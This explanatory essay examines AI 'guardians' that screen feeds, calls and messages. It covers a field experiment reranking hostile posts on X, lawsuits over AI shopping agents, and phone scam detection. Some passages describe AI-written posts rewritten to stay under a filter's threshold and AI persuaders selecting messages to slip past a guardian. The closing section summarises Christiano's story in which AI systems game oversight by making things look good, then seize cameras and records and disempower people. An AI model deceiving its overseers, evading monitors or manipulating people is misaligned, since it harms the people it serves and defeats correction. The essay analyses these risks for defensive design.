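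The proposal doesn't explain how to measure someone's long-term good. Its author hoped that building wrappers would be a low-stakes way to study the problem. One reader had already avoided the problem by leaving the decision to the user. This reader's tool recorded which videos YouTube recommends alongside each other, mapped these links, and let the user pick a region of the map to watch from. Its builder wasn't yet satisfied with its accuracy and thought it would work much better with data from many users, which a new tool doesn't have.

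### Asking people what was worth their time

Forethought proposes to measure a post's value by whether the user is still glad, days or weeks later, to have seen it. Its design for an "aligned recommender system" works roughly like this:

1. The system collects possible items from several places, including accounts the user follows, things she meant to read later, well-reviewed pieces on topics she has asked about, and popular posts. It pays for access where necessary.
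2. It rates each item on several qualities, using the content and other people's reviews.
3. It predicts which items she would endorse having seen and shows her those. She can also ask for something in particular, such as a challenge or some light entertainment.
4. A few days later, it asks her which items were worthwhile.
5. It uses the answers to improve its predictions.

Collecting posts from several sources matters because a wrapper can only rearrange what the platform sends. If 27 of the 30 posts in a batch take the same side, reordering them won't supply the missing arguments.

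The delay matters too, because Ruth might rate a long quarrel about parking highly on Monday night, while she is still caught up in it, and by Thursday wish she had gone to bed. But people will answer only so many questions. If she reads 60 posts a day and answers questions about three, the system has to guess what she thought of the other 57. Clicks are the easiest evidence to get, but the system is supposed to correct for them.

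Forethought therefore suggests combining several kinds of evidence, so that the system doesn't pursue any one of them too far. It could look at what draws Ruth in, whether one item led her to others she valued, and when she would have preferred to do something else. Occasional longer interviews would show whether its predictions were right. Forethought acknowledges that people may not know what they want from a feed or remember accurately what was useful. Collecting the data on long-term preferences needed to build a good system may also require a good system in the first place.

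Asking users later whether a post was useful is a better test of wasted time than of persuasion. If a post has convinced Ruth that her boiler is about to fail, she will probably rate it as very useful a few days later because she still believes it. In the political experiments, persuasion faded over months, so asking her then would be too early, and by the time the effect had worn off she would hardly remember the post.

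### A field experiment on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a wrapper on real feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign to find out whether seeing less political hostility would make people feel warmer towards the other party (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025). The 1,256 participants were American users of X (formerly Twitter) who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

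The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) describes the method. Participants used a browser extension for ten days. For the first three days, the extension only took measurements, and for the next seven it changed the feeds of participants in the treatment groups. Whenever they opened X's main feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which scored and reordered them. This added about three seconds the first time the feed opened.

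On the server, a language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of eight attitudes each one expressed. The eight were hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, social distrust, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and biased treatment of political facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. At the start, about one in ten posts that participants saw met this threshold.

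In one of two parallel experiments, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to fit the reader's political views. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed and in a final survey the day after the experiment.

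| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth in the final survey (95% confidence interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in the feed surveys | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger in the feed surveys, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness in the feed surveys, from 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

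Two degrees is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues point out that feelings between the parties in the US have taken about three years to grow that much colder. The effect is impressive for a treatment as mild as a week of reordering, although both confidence intervals come close to zero. The final survey also came too soon to show how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were significant while people were using the feed but not in the final survey.

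The study's design makes it likely that the reordering caused the change. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and 74.2% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few people could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. Earlier experiments on feeds had given mixed results. On Facebook and Instagram, for example, showing posts in chronological order had no detectable effect on polarisation around the 2020 election. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that such changes were too diffuse because they didn't target the posts most likely to polarise people.

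Adding hostile posts lowered warmth by about as much as removing them raised it, although the additions were far smaller. The extension typically inserted five or six posts a day, while in the other experiment it removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts people would have seen. The estimates are too imprecise for a firm comparison, and the inserted posts may have been unusually effective because they matched the reader's views. But if a few posts can have that much effect, a guardian that lets through a small share of hostile posts may protect its user less than one would expect from its filtering rate.

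The experiment also offers evidence on whether platforms whose income depends on engagement would lose money. Neither change had a significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they posted, replied, liked or reposted. But the results don't rule out a loss. In the experiment that reduced hostility, people in the control group reposted 0.74% of posts and those in the treatment group reposted 0.46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

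### Posts written to get past the filter

The trial shows that software outside a platform's control can change a feed enough to affect how people feel, but it didn't test whether such software would work against a persuader who knows about it. The people who wrote the posts had no reason to avoid the extension's scoring rule, and hardly any of them could have known it existed.

A persuader who knew the rule could stay below the threshold by having a language model score each draft as the extension does and rewrite any post that expressed four of the attitudes until it expressed three. A post that expressed only hostility and support for violence would score two and keep its place in the feed. The developer could keep the rule secret or change it often, but then users couldn't check what the software was doing to their feeds.

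A persuader might also avoid hostility, since calm, factual posts would score zero. The extension worked well for its specific purpose, but someone who wanted to sell Ruth a cover plan could easily evade it.

Researchers could measure this by repeating the trial with a persuasive model writing some of the posts in consenting participants' feeds. The model would try to shift their views on a harmless question, and would be given the scoring rule in some runs but not in others. If the extension protected people only when the model didn't have the rule, its success on ordinary posts would be weak evidence of how well it works against an AI that adapts.

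### How the score decides what Ruth sees

Suppose Ruth has five posts waiting one evening and time for three. A model has predicted, out of 10, how much each post will engage her and how worthwhile she will find it in hindsight on Thursday. It has also scored each post for political hostility on the same 0-to-8 scale that the researchers used on X.

| Post | Engagement | Worthwhile later | Hostility |
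|---|---|---|---|
| A furious attack on the council's plan to ban gas boilers | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| A video of a dog stuck in a cat flap | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| A friend's photos of her new baby | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Accurate figures on boiler failures, posted by an AI for the firm that sells cover plans | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| An explanation of what the council's plan requires | 4 | 9 | 0 |

If the software ranks by engagement, Ruth sees the attack, the dog and the baby. If it also moves down any post with a hostility score of four or more, she sees the dog, the baby and the boiler figures. The filter works as intended, but a persuader's post replaces the attack. If the software ranks by what she will endorse later, she sees the explanation, the baby and the boiler figures.

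Most systems would probably mix several scores, so the weights matter as well. Let *E* be a post's engagement score, *L* its later score and *w* the weight on the later score, between 0 and 1. The combined score is

(1 − *w*) × *E* + *w* × *L*.

At a weight of 0.40, the furious attack scores 6.2 and the explanation 6.0, so the attack comes first. At 0.45, they score 5.85 and 6.25, so the explanation comes first. Ruth probably wouldn't notice such a small change in a setting, but it could determine whether she reads about the plan or only gets angry about it.

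The company that owns the platform is a poor choice to set these weights, because it earns more when *w* is low. Independent researchers have less to gain, but their choices can be disputed too. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight attitudes from earlier work that considers them threats to democracy whichever party's supporters hold them. But an angry, accurate post about a politician who refuses to accept an election result might express several of them. Moving that post down the feed could make readers feel warmer towards the other party by keeping them less informed.

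One of the researchers, quoted by her employer, Northeastern University, said the team removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". This is a real safeguard, since anyone who scrolled far enough could still find every post. But someone with worse intentions could still misuse the method, because people read only a small part of what is available and most participants never noticed that the order had changed.

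If a crowd sets the score instead, organised groups can manipulate it. One reader of the 2022 proposal expected people to organise on Twitter to flag everything from their opponents as clickbait. Forethought's design includes an option for users to share reviews, which a persuader could flood with fake ones. If 20 real readers give a post an average of 3 out of 10 and 30 fake accounts give it 10, the average rises to 7.2.

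Another participant in the 2022 discussion suggested letting people form groups, each with its own rules, and join as many as they like. This seems the most promising approach, provided that Ruth can see which posts the software moved and why, and can switch to another group's score. But neighbours who use different scores would see fewer of the same posts. Many people would also never change the default, so whoever set it would still choose for them, and could sell exceptions to advertisers, as makers of ad blockers have done.

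### Whether a platform can refuse

Ruth can choose a score only if her software can access the feed. Forethought expects platforms to resist add-ons that direct attention away from the posts that earn money. The extension in the experiment needed no help from X, but it ran only in Chrome and Edge, and participants had to use the X website instead of the phone app. Two American lawsuits, one about a tool for controlling a feed and the other about a shopping agent, concern what a platform can do if it objects to outside software.

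Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would let Facebook users automatically unfollow all their friends, groups and pages, effectively emptying their feeds. He held back because Facebook's owner, Meta, had threatened to sue a British developer over a similar tool, according to *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case page by the Knight Institute, the free-speech organisation that represented him. In May 2024 he asked a federal court in California to declare the extension legal before he released it.

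His main argument relied on Section 230, the US law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. The law also protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. The digital rights group EFF and two other civil liberties organisations supported him. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) argues that Congress intended this immunity for tools that give users more control. If the court disagreed, Zuckerman wanted it to rule that the extension broke neither Meta's terms of service nor federal and Californian laws on computer access.

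The court answered none of these questions. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley granted Meta's motion to dismiss in November 2024, but left Zuckerman free to sue again. In the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*, one of his lawyers is disappointed that Zuckerman apparently has to write the software first. The institute now lists the case as concluded. A developer who wants to know whether a feed tool is legal may therefore have to build it and risk a lawsuit.

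The other case, which has produced more law, concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When someone asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

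In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. She ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her as writing that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court put the order on hold a week later. If the judge's view had prevailed, Ruth's consent would not have been enough to let a guardian work inside her account.

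On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* summarises the opinion, which Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote for the panel. He reasoned that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the user "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The judges also applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, and worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminals. They limited the ruling to the facts before them.

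Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set conditions for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The concern is reasonable, because an agent with access to an account can do damage, and a website can't easily tell a guardian agent from a malicious one. The court refused the rehearing on 10 September.

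### What carries over from shopping to feeds

Much of the August reasoning seems to apply to a feed wrapper. In the experiment on X, the user's browser fetched the posts, and the extension sent them to the researchers' server for scoring. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon in Perplexity's case, then the user, not the researchers, would seem to be the one accessing X. A wrapper also does less than a shopping agent, since it changes what appears on the screen but doesn't click or buy anything.

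Zuckerman's extension is closer to the shopping agent, because it would act inside someone's account. The ruling would still help him if he sued again, because Ninth Circuit decisions bind the court where he brought his case and the panel reached the same conclusion about California's computer-access law. A Knight Institute lawyer calls the decision "a win for user control" in the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

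But the decision does not settle any questions about Section 230 or contracts. Amazon has since relied more on its contracts with customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them, so a dispute over those facts could matter a great deal.

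Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that can shop for its users. Meta had itself threatened the maker of a tool for Meta's users. People who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breaks conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted. Ruth could therefore lose her account for using a guardian, even if no court considers the guardian a hacker.

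Some of Amazon's objections to Muse would be hard for any guardian to meet. Amazon complains that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing. A guardian that identified itself would be more honest but also easy to block, and the platforms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to block it. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, but a guardian meant to protect people from personalised selling would do this on purpose.

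The case against Perplexity continues. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). So the appeals court's decision protects Perplexity only in part, and developers of feed tools still can't be sure of their legal position.

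*Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that some users sued Perplexity in late November, alleging that Comet collected their browsing histories and sent them to the company even after they had opted out. No court has ruled on the claim, but the risk applies to any wrapper that sends a feed elsewhere for scoring, because whoever runs the server can learn what Ruth reads and what she lingers over. A model on her own device could score the posts without sending them to anyone, though it would have to be small enough to run there.

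## Scam screening on phones and warnings before risky decisions

Phones already run small models like this to catch fraud. People in the UK lost more than £629 million to scams in the first half of 2025, according to UK Finance figures cited in Morgan's article for the consumer group Which?, *How to screen calls on your iPhone, Android phone and landline*. About one in six reported cases involved a phone call.

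Suppose a caller tells Ruth he is Daniel from her bank's fraud team. He says someone is emptying her account and she must move £8,000 to a "safe account" while he stays on the line. The caller could be a person or an AI.

### Google's warnings during calls and chats

If Ruth had a recent Google Pixel phone and had turned on Scam Detection, it could warn her during the call. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page, it works like this:

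1. The software runs in the background of calls that could be scams.
2. It beeps at the start and every few minutes, so that both people know it is on.
3. A model on the phone compares the conversation with what Google knows about how scammers operate.
4. If a scam is likely, the phone shows an alert, makes a sound and vibrates. Ruth can tap "End call" or "Not a scam".

The phone doesn't store the conversation or send it anywhere. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds that the software never runs on calls with the user's contacts. This protects private conversations, but Ruth would get no alert if the bad advice came from her brother.

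The same page describes the case of Majik B., an IT professional in California. A caller who knew his name and address told him about a suspicious charge, and he stayed on the line until the alert appeared. He then hung up and found no such charge in his bank's app. This is a single success story chosen by the company, but it shows how an alert can help by interrupting a conversation long enough for someone to check the facts elsewhere.

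A similar feature checks notifications from chat apps. It also runs on the phone, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*, but it works only in English and gives no alerts while the user is in the chat app.

Some frauds take weeks and contain no suspicious message at the start. In October 2026, Google announced an optional setting in its Messages app that uses larger models to analyse longer exchanges with unknown senders. Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* describes Google's example, in which a stranger sends a photo, learns it's the wrong number, and then asks for the recipient's name. The larger models run in an encrypted system in Google's data centres. Google says even its own staff can't see into this system, and Ruth would have to trust that claim to use the better detector.

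### Apple's call screening and its check for coaching

Apple's Call Screening works before Ruth hears the caller. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains that the phone answers calls from unknown numbers, asks for the caller's name and reason for calling, and only then rings and shows the reply. Ruth can also send all such calls straight to voicemail.

This is a simple restricted interface, because Daniel has to get past it with a line or two of text, which doesn't carry his urgent tone. But the phone doesn't check whether his reply is true. If he answers "Daniel, bank fraud team, about a payment leaving your account", Ruth will probably pick up. Screening should work best against recorded calls, since an AI caller can answer the phone's question and a recording can't.

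Digital Trends' *Google's new scam defenses on Android can hide your bank details* describes a system that Google runs with banks in Brazil. When someone claims to be calling from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's official app and hangs up if the bank didn't place the call. The caller's skill at persuasion makes no difference, because the software never evaluates what the caller says. Google reports that the system has blocked more than three million calls since June 2026.

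Apple's newest protection, introduced in *Meet Trust Insights*, a talk for app developers, uses a person's behaviour to estimate whether someone else is coaching them. When Ruth enters the £8,000 payment, her bank's app can request an estimate. The phone analyses timing, patterns of use and basic sensor data, but not the content of her messages, mail or photos. Only one value leaves the phone, and Apple may combine it with information about her account. The bank's app then receives one of three results: unknown, medium or high.

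In Apple's example, a user is about to send a large sum to someone who claims to be a doctor treating a relative. The estimated scam risk is medium, so the app displays a warning and delays the payment. Apple advises developers against blocking a payment based on this estimate alone.

This approach doesn't require the software to understand the persuader's argument, so it could help against a persuader whose messages look harmless, as long as the victim acts rushed or follows instructions. It would probably miss a victim who has come to trust an adviser over many months and pays calmly.

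Apple gives developers conflicting guidance on what to do when the risk is unknown. The speaker warns them never to treat an unknown result as low risk, but the sample code in the written documentation, *Trust Insights*, skips an extra check in that case. A bank that copied the code would make fraud easier whenever the system failed to detect it.

| Protection | What it examines | Where it runs | What it can do | At first |
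|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, calls | Conversation in suspicious calls | Phone | Warn | Off |
| Google, chat notifications | New messages | Phone | Warn | On |
| Google, longer exchanges | Messages from unknown senders | Google's data centres | Warn | Off |
| Apple Call Screening | Caller's name and reason | Apple's guide doesn't specify | Answer, then ring | Off |
| Apple's coaching check | User's behaviour before a risky action | Phone and Apple's servers | Let an app warn or delay | Off |

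iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26* is the source for the Call Screening default. The coaching check is called Impersonation Risk Detection in the iPhone's settings. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 has a hidden anti-scam setting* reports that the check can take up to 24 hours to start working, so Ruth couldn't count on it if she turned it on during Daniel's call. Most of these protections are off by default, so they mainly help people who already worry enough about fraud to look for them.

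### What the tests have measured

Google says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total covers everything the software blocked or flagged as possible spam or fraud, including ordinary junk and false alarms.

Google was also involved in most of the comparisons between phones. Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025) examined four phones for a month and states that Google commissioned the work. Google also paid for a 2026 assessment of 31 built-in features. Google reports that Android phones did better overall, but a phone with more protective features doesn't necessarily stop more fraud.

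Omdia's *Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (2026), which Google hosts, gives the Pixel 10 Pro 75% for protection against scams and phishing, the Samsung Galaxy S25 50%, and the iPhone 17 Pro Max 25%. These scores are marks given in steps of 25, not the percentage of scams each phone caught. All the phones missed some phishing attempts in the test. Apple has since added its coaching check.

Google (2025) also worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 5,100 smartphone users in the US, Brazil and India, all of whom had encountered a scam attempt on their phones. Android Authority reports that iPhone users were 65% more likely than Android users to report three or more scam texts in a week. The answers rely on people's memories, and scammers may target iPhone and Android owners at different rates, so the survey can't show that the software caused the difference.

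Which? has tested call blocking on landline phones, but Morgan reports no test of the screening on mobiles. No independent field test seems to have measured the two figures Ruth would most want to know, the share of fraudulent calls the software catches and the share of honest calls it flags.

### Why people ignore correct warnings

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls from unknown numbers are fraudulent. A detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest calls, or about 100, so only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts are correct. Someone who has seen about eleven false alerts for every correct one has good reason to dismiss the next without reading it, a response researchers call warning fatigue.

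Google analyses only suspicious calls, which should reduce false alarms. If a first check narrowed the 10,000 calls to 500 without losing any fraudulent ones, the same detector would wrongly flag about 5 calls, and 9 of its 14 alerts would be correct.

The best-known field data come from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was that a site couldn't prove its identity, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's.

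Browser makers have since redesigned these warnings, so the percentages are out of date. But they show that people don't ignore all warnings, and that design makes a large difference. Identity warnings often appeared because the owner of an honest site had made a mistake. In Chrome, people clicked past the most common type faster and more often than the rarer ones, as warning fatigue would predict.

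Getting people to heed a phone warning is harder, because nobody in those studies was arguing against the browser's warning. Daniel can tell Ruth that the thieves have got into her phone and that it may label him a fraud. The alert will then seem to prove him right, and he can ask her to tap "Not a scam". In a chat, this would also turn off detection for that conversation for a while.

Giving reasons might help, as it did in the simulations with wardens. But neither the simulations nor the DISARM study involved real money or a caller pressing for an immediate answer.

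A good alert for Ruth would therefore say that banks never ask customers to move money to a safe account, and tell her to call the number on her card. That would give her a reason for doubt that Daniel has to answer, and something to do other than argue with him. Google's chat warnings show the explanation only after the user taps a "Likely scam" button, which someone under pressure may not do.

### A guardian for risky decisions of all kinds

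Forethought's research note describing its recommender system also sketches a "guardian angel" that would work across a person's mail, chats, documents and phone. It would step in when the person was about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to their stated values. One suggested starting point is a plugin that detects an angry email and offers to hold it until the sender has cooled down.

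To gather context, the guardian would look at Ruth's recent messages and typing, the people she deals with, her calendar and her earlier commitments. It would see that she has never paid this account before and has been on the phone to an unknown number for 25 minutes. Forethought wants the data to stay on her device where possible, because such a detailed record creates its own privacy risks.

Some classifiers would look for particular kinds of trouble, such as financial, legal or personal problems. Others would look for "hot states", such as tiredness, hurry or distress, in which people make decisions they later regret. Suppose Ruth is on a call while using her bank's app to send a large sum to a new payee. She has typed the account number wrong twice and keeps switching between the call and the app. Either sign could be innocent, but together with the new payee and the large sum they suggest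 trouble.

**Responding.** Forethought proposes five levels of response, from doing nothing to alerting a trusted person, and would choose between them by the severity and context of the problem. It gives no exact rule, but one possibility is to compare costs. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *L* the amount Ruth would lose, *s* the share of frauds that a response prevents, and *c* what the response costs her each time in delay and annoyance. The guardian would then choose the response with the highest value of

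*p* × *L* × *s* − *c*.

The values of *s* and *c* in this table are invented because nobody has measured them. The last two columns give the chance of fraud above which each response is the best choice, up to the threshold for the next response.

| Response | Ruth's case | *s* | *c* | £8,000 payment | £80 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The payment goes through | 0% | £0 | 0% | 0% |
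| Subtle cue | A coloured mark by the payee's name | 5% | £0.02 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Gentle question | Did someone ask you to pay this? | 20% | £0.50 | 0.04% | 4% |
| Explicit warning | An explanation of safe-account fraud | 40% | £3 | 0.16% | 16% |
| Trusted person | A message to her brother | 80% | £50 | 1.5% | Never |

For an £80 payment, the guardian would never contact Ruth's brother, even if it were certain of fraud. For £8,000, it would contact him at a 1.5% chance of fraud, though more than 98 of every 100 messages sent at that probability would concern honest payments. He too might then develop warning fatigue and stop reading them. A hot state makes the choice harder, because a warning is less effective if Ruth is too frightened to take it in, which gives the guardian more reason to involve someone else.

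Forethought also wants the guardian to offer one-click alternatives, such as postponing the decision or asking for a second opinion. For Ruth, the most useful might be a button that schedules the payment for ten the next morning. The delay would hardly inconvenience her if the payment is legitimate, and Daniel would have to keep her convinced overnight.

All this is still a design. Forethought considers every part of it feasible, but expects people to find such a guardian annoying until it is very reliable. Forethought suggests starting with organisations where mistakes are expensive, such as finance firms, which may accept more interruptions to avoid a disastrous trade.

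### Paternalism and settings chosen in advance

Ruth is an adult and the £8,000 is hers. A guardian that delays her payment and messages her brother puts its judgement above hers, perhaps because software has classified her as upset. Forethought acknowledges that people could find guardian angels too paternalistic, and suggests presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes. That might make them more popular, but it doesn't answer the objection.

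A better answer is that Ruth can choose the settings in advance, like the rules she might give a digital twin. If she decides on a quiet Sunday that large payments to anyone new should wait until the next morning, the guardian that delays her transfer on Tuesday is carrying out her own decision. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be released.

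The arrangement works only if Ruth can't easily undo it while Daniel is persuading her. If she can cancel the delay with one tap, he will tell her to do it. But she still needs some way to cancel it so that she can pay for a real emergency. Apple's coaching check is a compromise. It may stay on for a while after the user turns it off, in case a fraudster talked them into it.

Google has made a different compromise with Advanced Protection, a set of stricter security settings for Android. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a new pause button that turns the protection off for three hours and then back on. Users don't have to remember to turn it back on, but three hours is long enough for Daniel to finish. When a persuader is still on the line, it would be safer if users could strengthen their settings at once but had to wait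 before weakening them.

Choosing in advance justifies some parts of Forethought's design better than others. A rule about the amount and the payee is easy to understand, and Ruth can tell whether the guardian has followed it. A rule that takes effect when software classifies her as distressed is much vaguer. She may have agreed to it on Sunday with no idea how often it would apply, and she can't easily prove on Tuesday that she is calm.

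The trusted person can also be the one causing harm. Some people need protection from a relative who controls their money, and someone caught in a romance fraud might name the fraudster as their trusted contact. Forethought makes involving a trusted person optional, which is essential. A delay before any new contact takes effect would also help, especially if the previous contact is told about the change.

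Many people will keep the settings that came with their phone, so the manufacturer will have chosen for them. Employers can also turn on Advanced Protection for the phones they manage. Staff may welcome it, but no one can justify it to them as a choice they made earlier. When people haven't chosen a guardian, the case for it has to rest on how much harm it prevents and how easily they can refuse it, so a warning is much easier to justify than a block.

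### From fraud to politics and values

Guardians are unusually well suited to catching fraud because the fraudster eventually has to ask for money, a password or control of a device, however long the conversation, and the guardian can watch for that request. Google's newer detectors look for frauds in which someone spends a long time building a relationship with the victim before suggesting an investment, but even these end with a payment. By contrast, a persuader who wants Ruth to distrust her brother or change her vote never has to ask for anything that looks unusual.

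Ruth can also check Daniel's story by ringing her bank, and if she has lost money, her account will show it. Developers can learn from such cases. Apple, for example, asks companies to report confirmed fraud, even months later, so that it can improve its model. Nobody can send a similar report that a voter's change of mind was fraudulent. Asking Ruth later wouldn't settle whether hers was, for the same reason that asking users later fails with persuasive posts in a feed.

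Almost everyone also agrees that the guardian should prevent scams. Ruth doesn't want to be robbed on Sunday or on Tuesday, and an honest bank doesn't want her to be robbed either. But people disagree about which political messages are manipulative, and many want to hear passionate appeals from their own side. A payment delayed by a false alarm can go through the next day, while a guardian that kept wrongly flagging one party's arguments could itself change how Ruth votes.

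Some of the tools should still carry over. Software could check whether a message really comes from the campaign it names, much as phones in Brazil check calls from banks. It would not have to judge the message's argument. A delay before any large donation would give Ruth time to talk to someone else. Checks for coaching might help when a persuader is rushing her towards a single act. They would help little against a persuader that slowly changes her beliefs, because she would then act freely, calmly and for reasons she considers her own.

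## A society in which AIs screen everyone's messages

A persuader could also change Ruth's beliefs through people she knows. If everyone had a guardian, hers would have to decide how far to trust a message from her brother, since someone else's AI might already have changed his mind. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, and Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, discussed this problem in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). They offered arguments and thought experiments but reported no tests.

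### Christiano's story and Dai's question

In the story, AI systems run factories, invest people's money and design other AI systems. People soon can't follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by their results. When an AI adviser puts someone's savings into a fraudulent fund, developers penalise such choices in training, and later advisers avoid anything that people would eventually recognise as fraud. People add cameras, audits, and audits of the auditors, but the systems have only learned to make things look good. In the end the systems seize the cameras and the records, which show good news forever, while the people are dead or powerless.

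At first, AI watchdogs prevent real trouble by explaining to people what they should worry about. Later, nobody can tell the true alarms from the false ones. Sceptical auditors always report a problem they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, other auditors always report that all is well, and people become numb to the warnings. Guardians could become useless in the same way if their principals couldn't check what the guardians said.

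Dai asked why nations, political factions and individuals in this world don't drive everyone mad with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that the AI systems are still good enough at defence that most people never see such material. When Dai asked how, he described several protections:

- People ignore messages from strangers, because there are far too many to read.
- Automated systems read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intends.
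- Senders put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and pay if the recipient would judge the message harmful on reflection.

A deposit can deter manipulation even if detection is poor. Suppose reviewers eventually catch one manipulative message in ten, and the sender then loses £20. Each manipulative message costs £2 on average, which is too much for anyone who hopes to make a few pence from each of a million people. But honest senders also lose £20 if reviewers wrongly flag their message, so some may keep controversial opinions to themselves.

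Christiano would screen messages even from people who aren't clever enough to manipulate him, because they may have AI advisers that are. He thought the whole problem was not especially hard in principle but that civilisation might still be unable to cope with it, and he compared it to computer security.

### Predicting what a message will do

He mainly argues that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose an attacker's AI writes 1,000 messages and picks the one most likely to make Ruth distrust her doctor. To choose, it has to predict her reaction to each. An equally capable guardian can make the same prediction when the message arrives, and can see that she would change her mind for a reason she wouldn't accept on reflection. It could then point out the error or hold the message back.

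Ruth's guardian may well be less capable than the attacker, and Dai argued in an earlier post that attackers are also easier to train. An AI learning to manipulate can easily measure its success by checking whether the target has adopted the belief. Training a defender is harder because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it isn't clear how to teach it the difference. The disagreements among human annotators described earlier support Dai on this point.

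Dai then gave Christiano a harder case. He imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, perhaps for a very long time, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began spreading it to his friends. The AI would try not to set off Christiano's filters, and the conversation would look like an ordinary discussion of right and wrong. It might contain a false philosophical claim, and neither Christiano nor his guardian would have a reliable method for finding the mistake.

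Christiano worked through a simple version, in which the attacker drafts a few replies that an honest person might write and always sends the most effective one. Suppose each message from an honest friend shifts Ruth's view by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point on a 100-point scale. After 25 messages, the total shift will usually be less than 10 points. If an AI drafts five such messages each time and sends the one that moves her furthest in its chosen direction, the average shift is about 1.16 points per message, or 29 points after 25. An honest friend could have written any one of those messages, but would be very unlikely to shift her view that far in total.

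Christiano expects a guardian to notice, after a few such messages, that the errors keep pointing the same way. But he points out that a friend who is right will also keep pushing Ruth in one direction. Her guardian can't see the drafts that an attacker threw away, so it may be unable to tell whether a run of persuasive messages reflects careful selection or good arguments. Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but Ruth and her guardian don't. That is still a serious gap, because learning such things is a large part of why people talk to each other.

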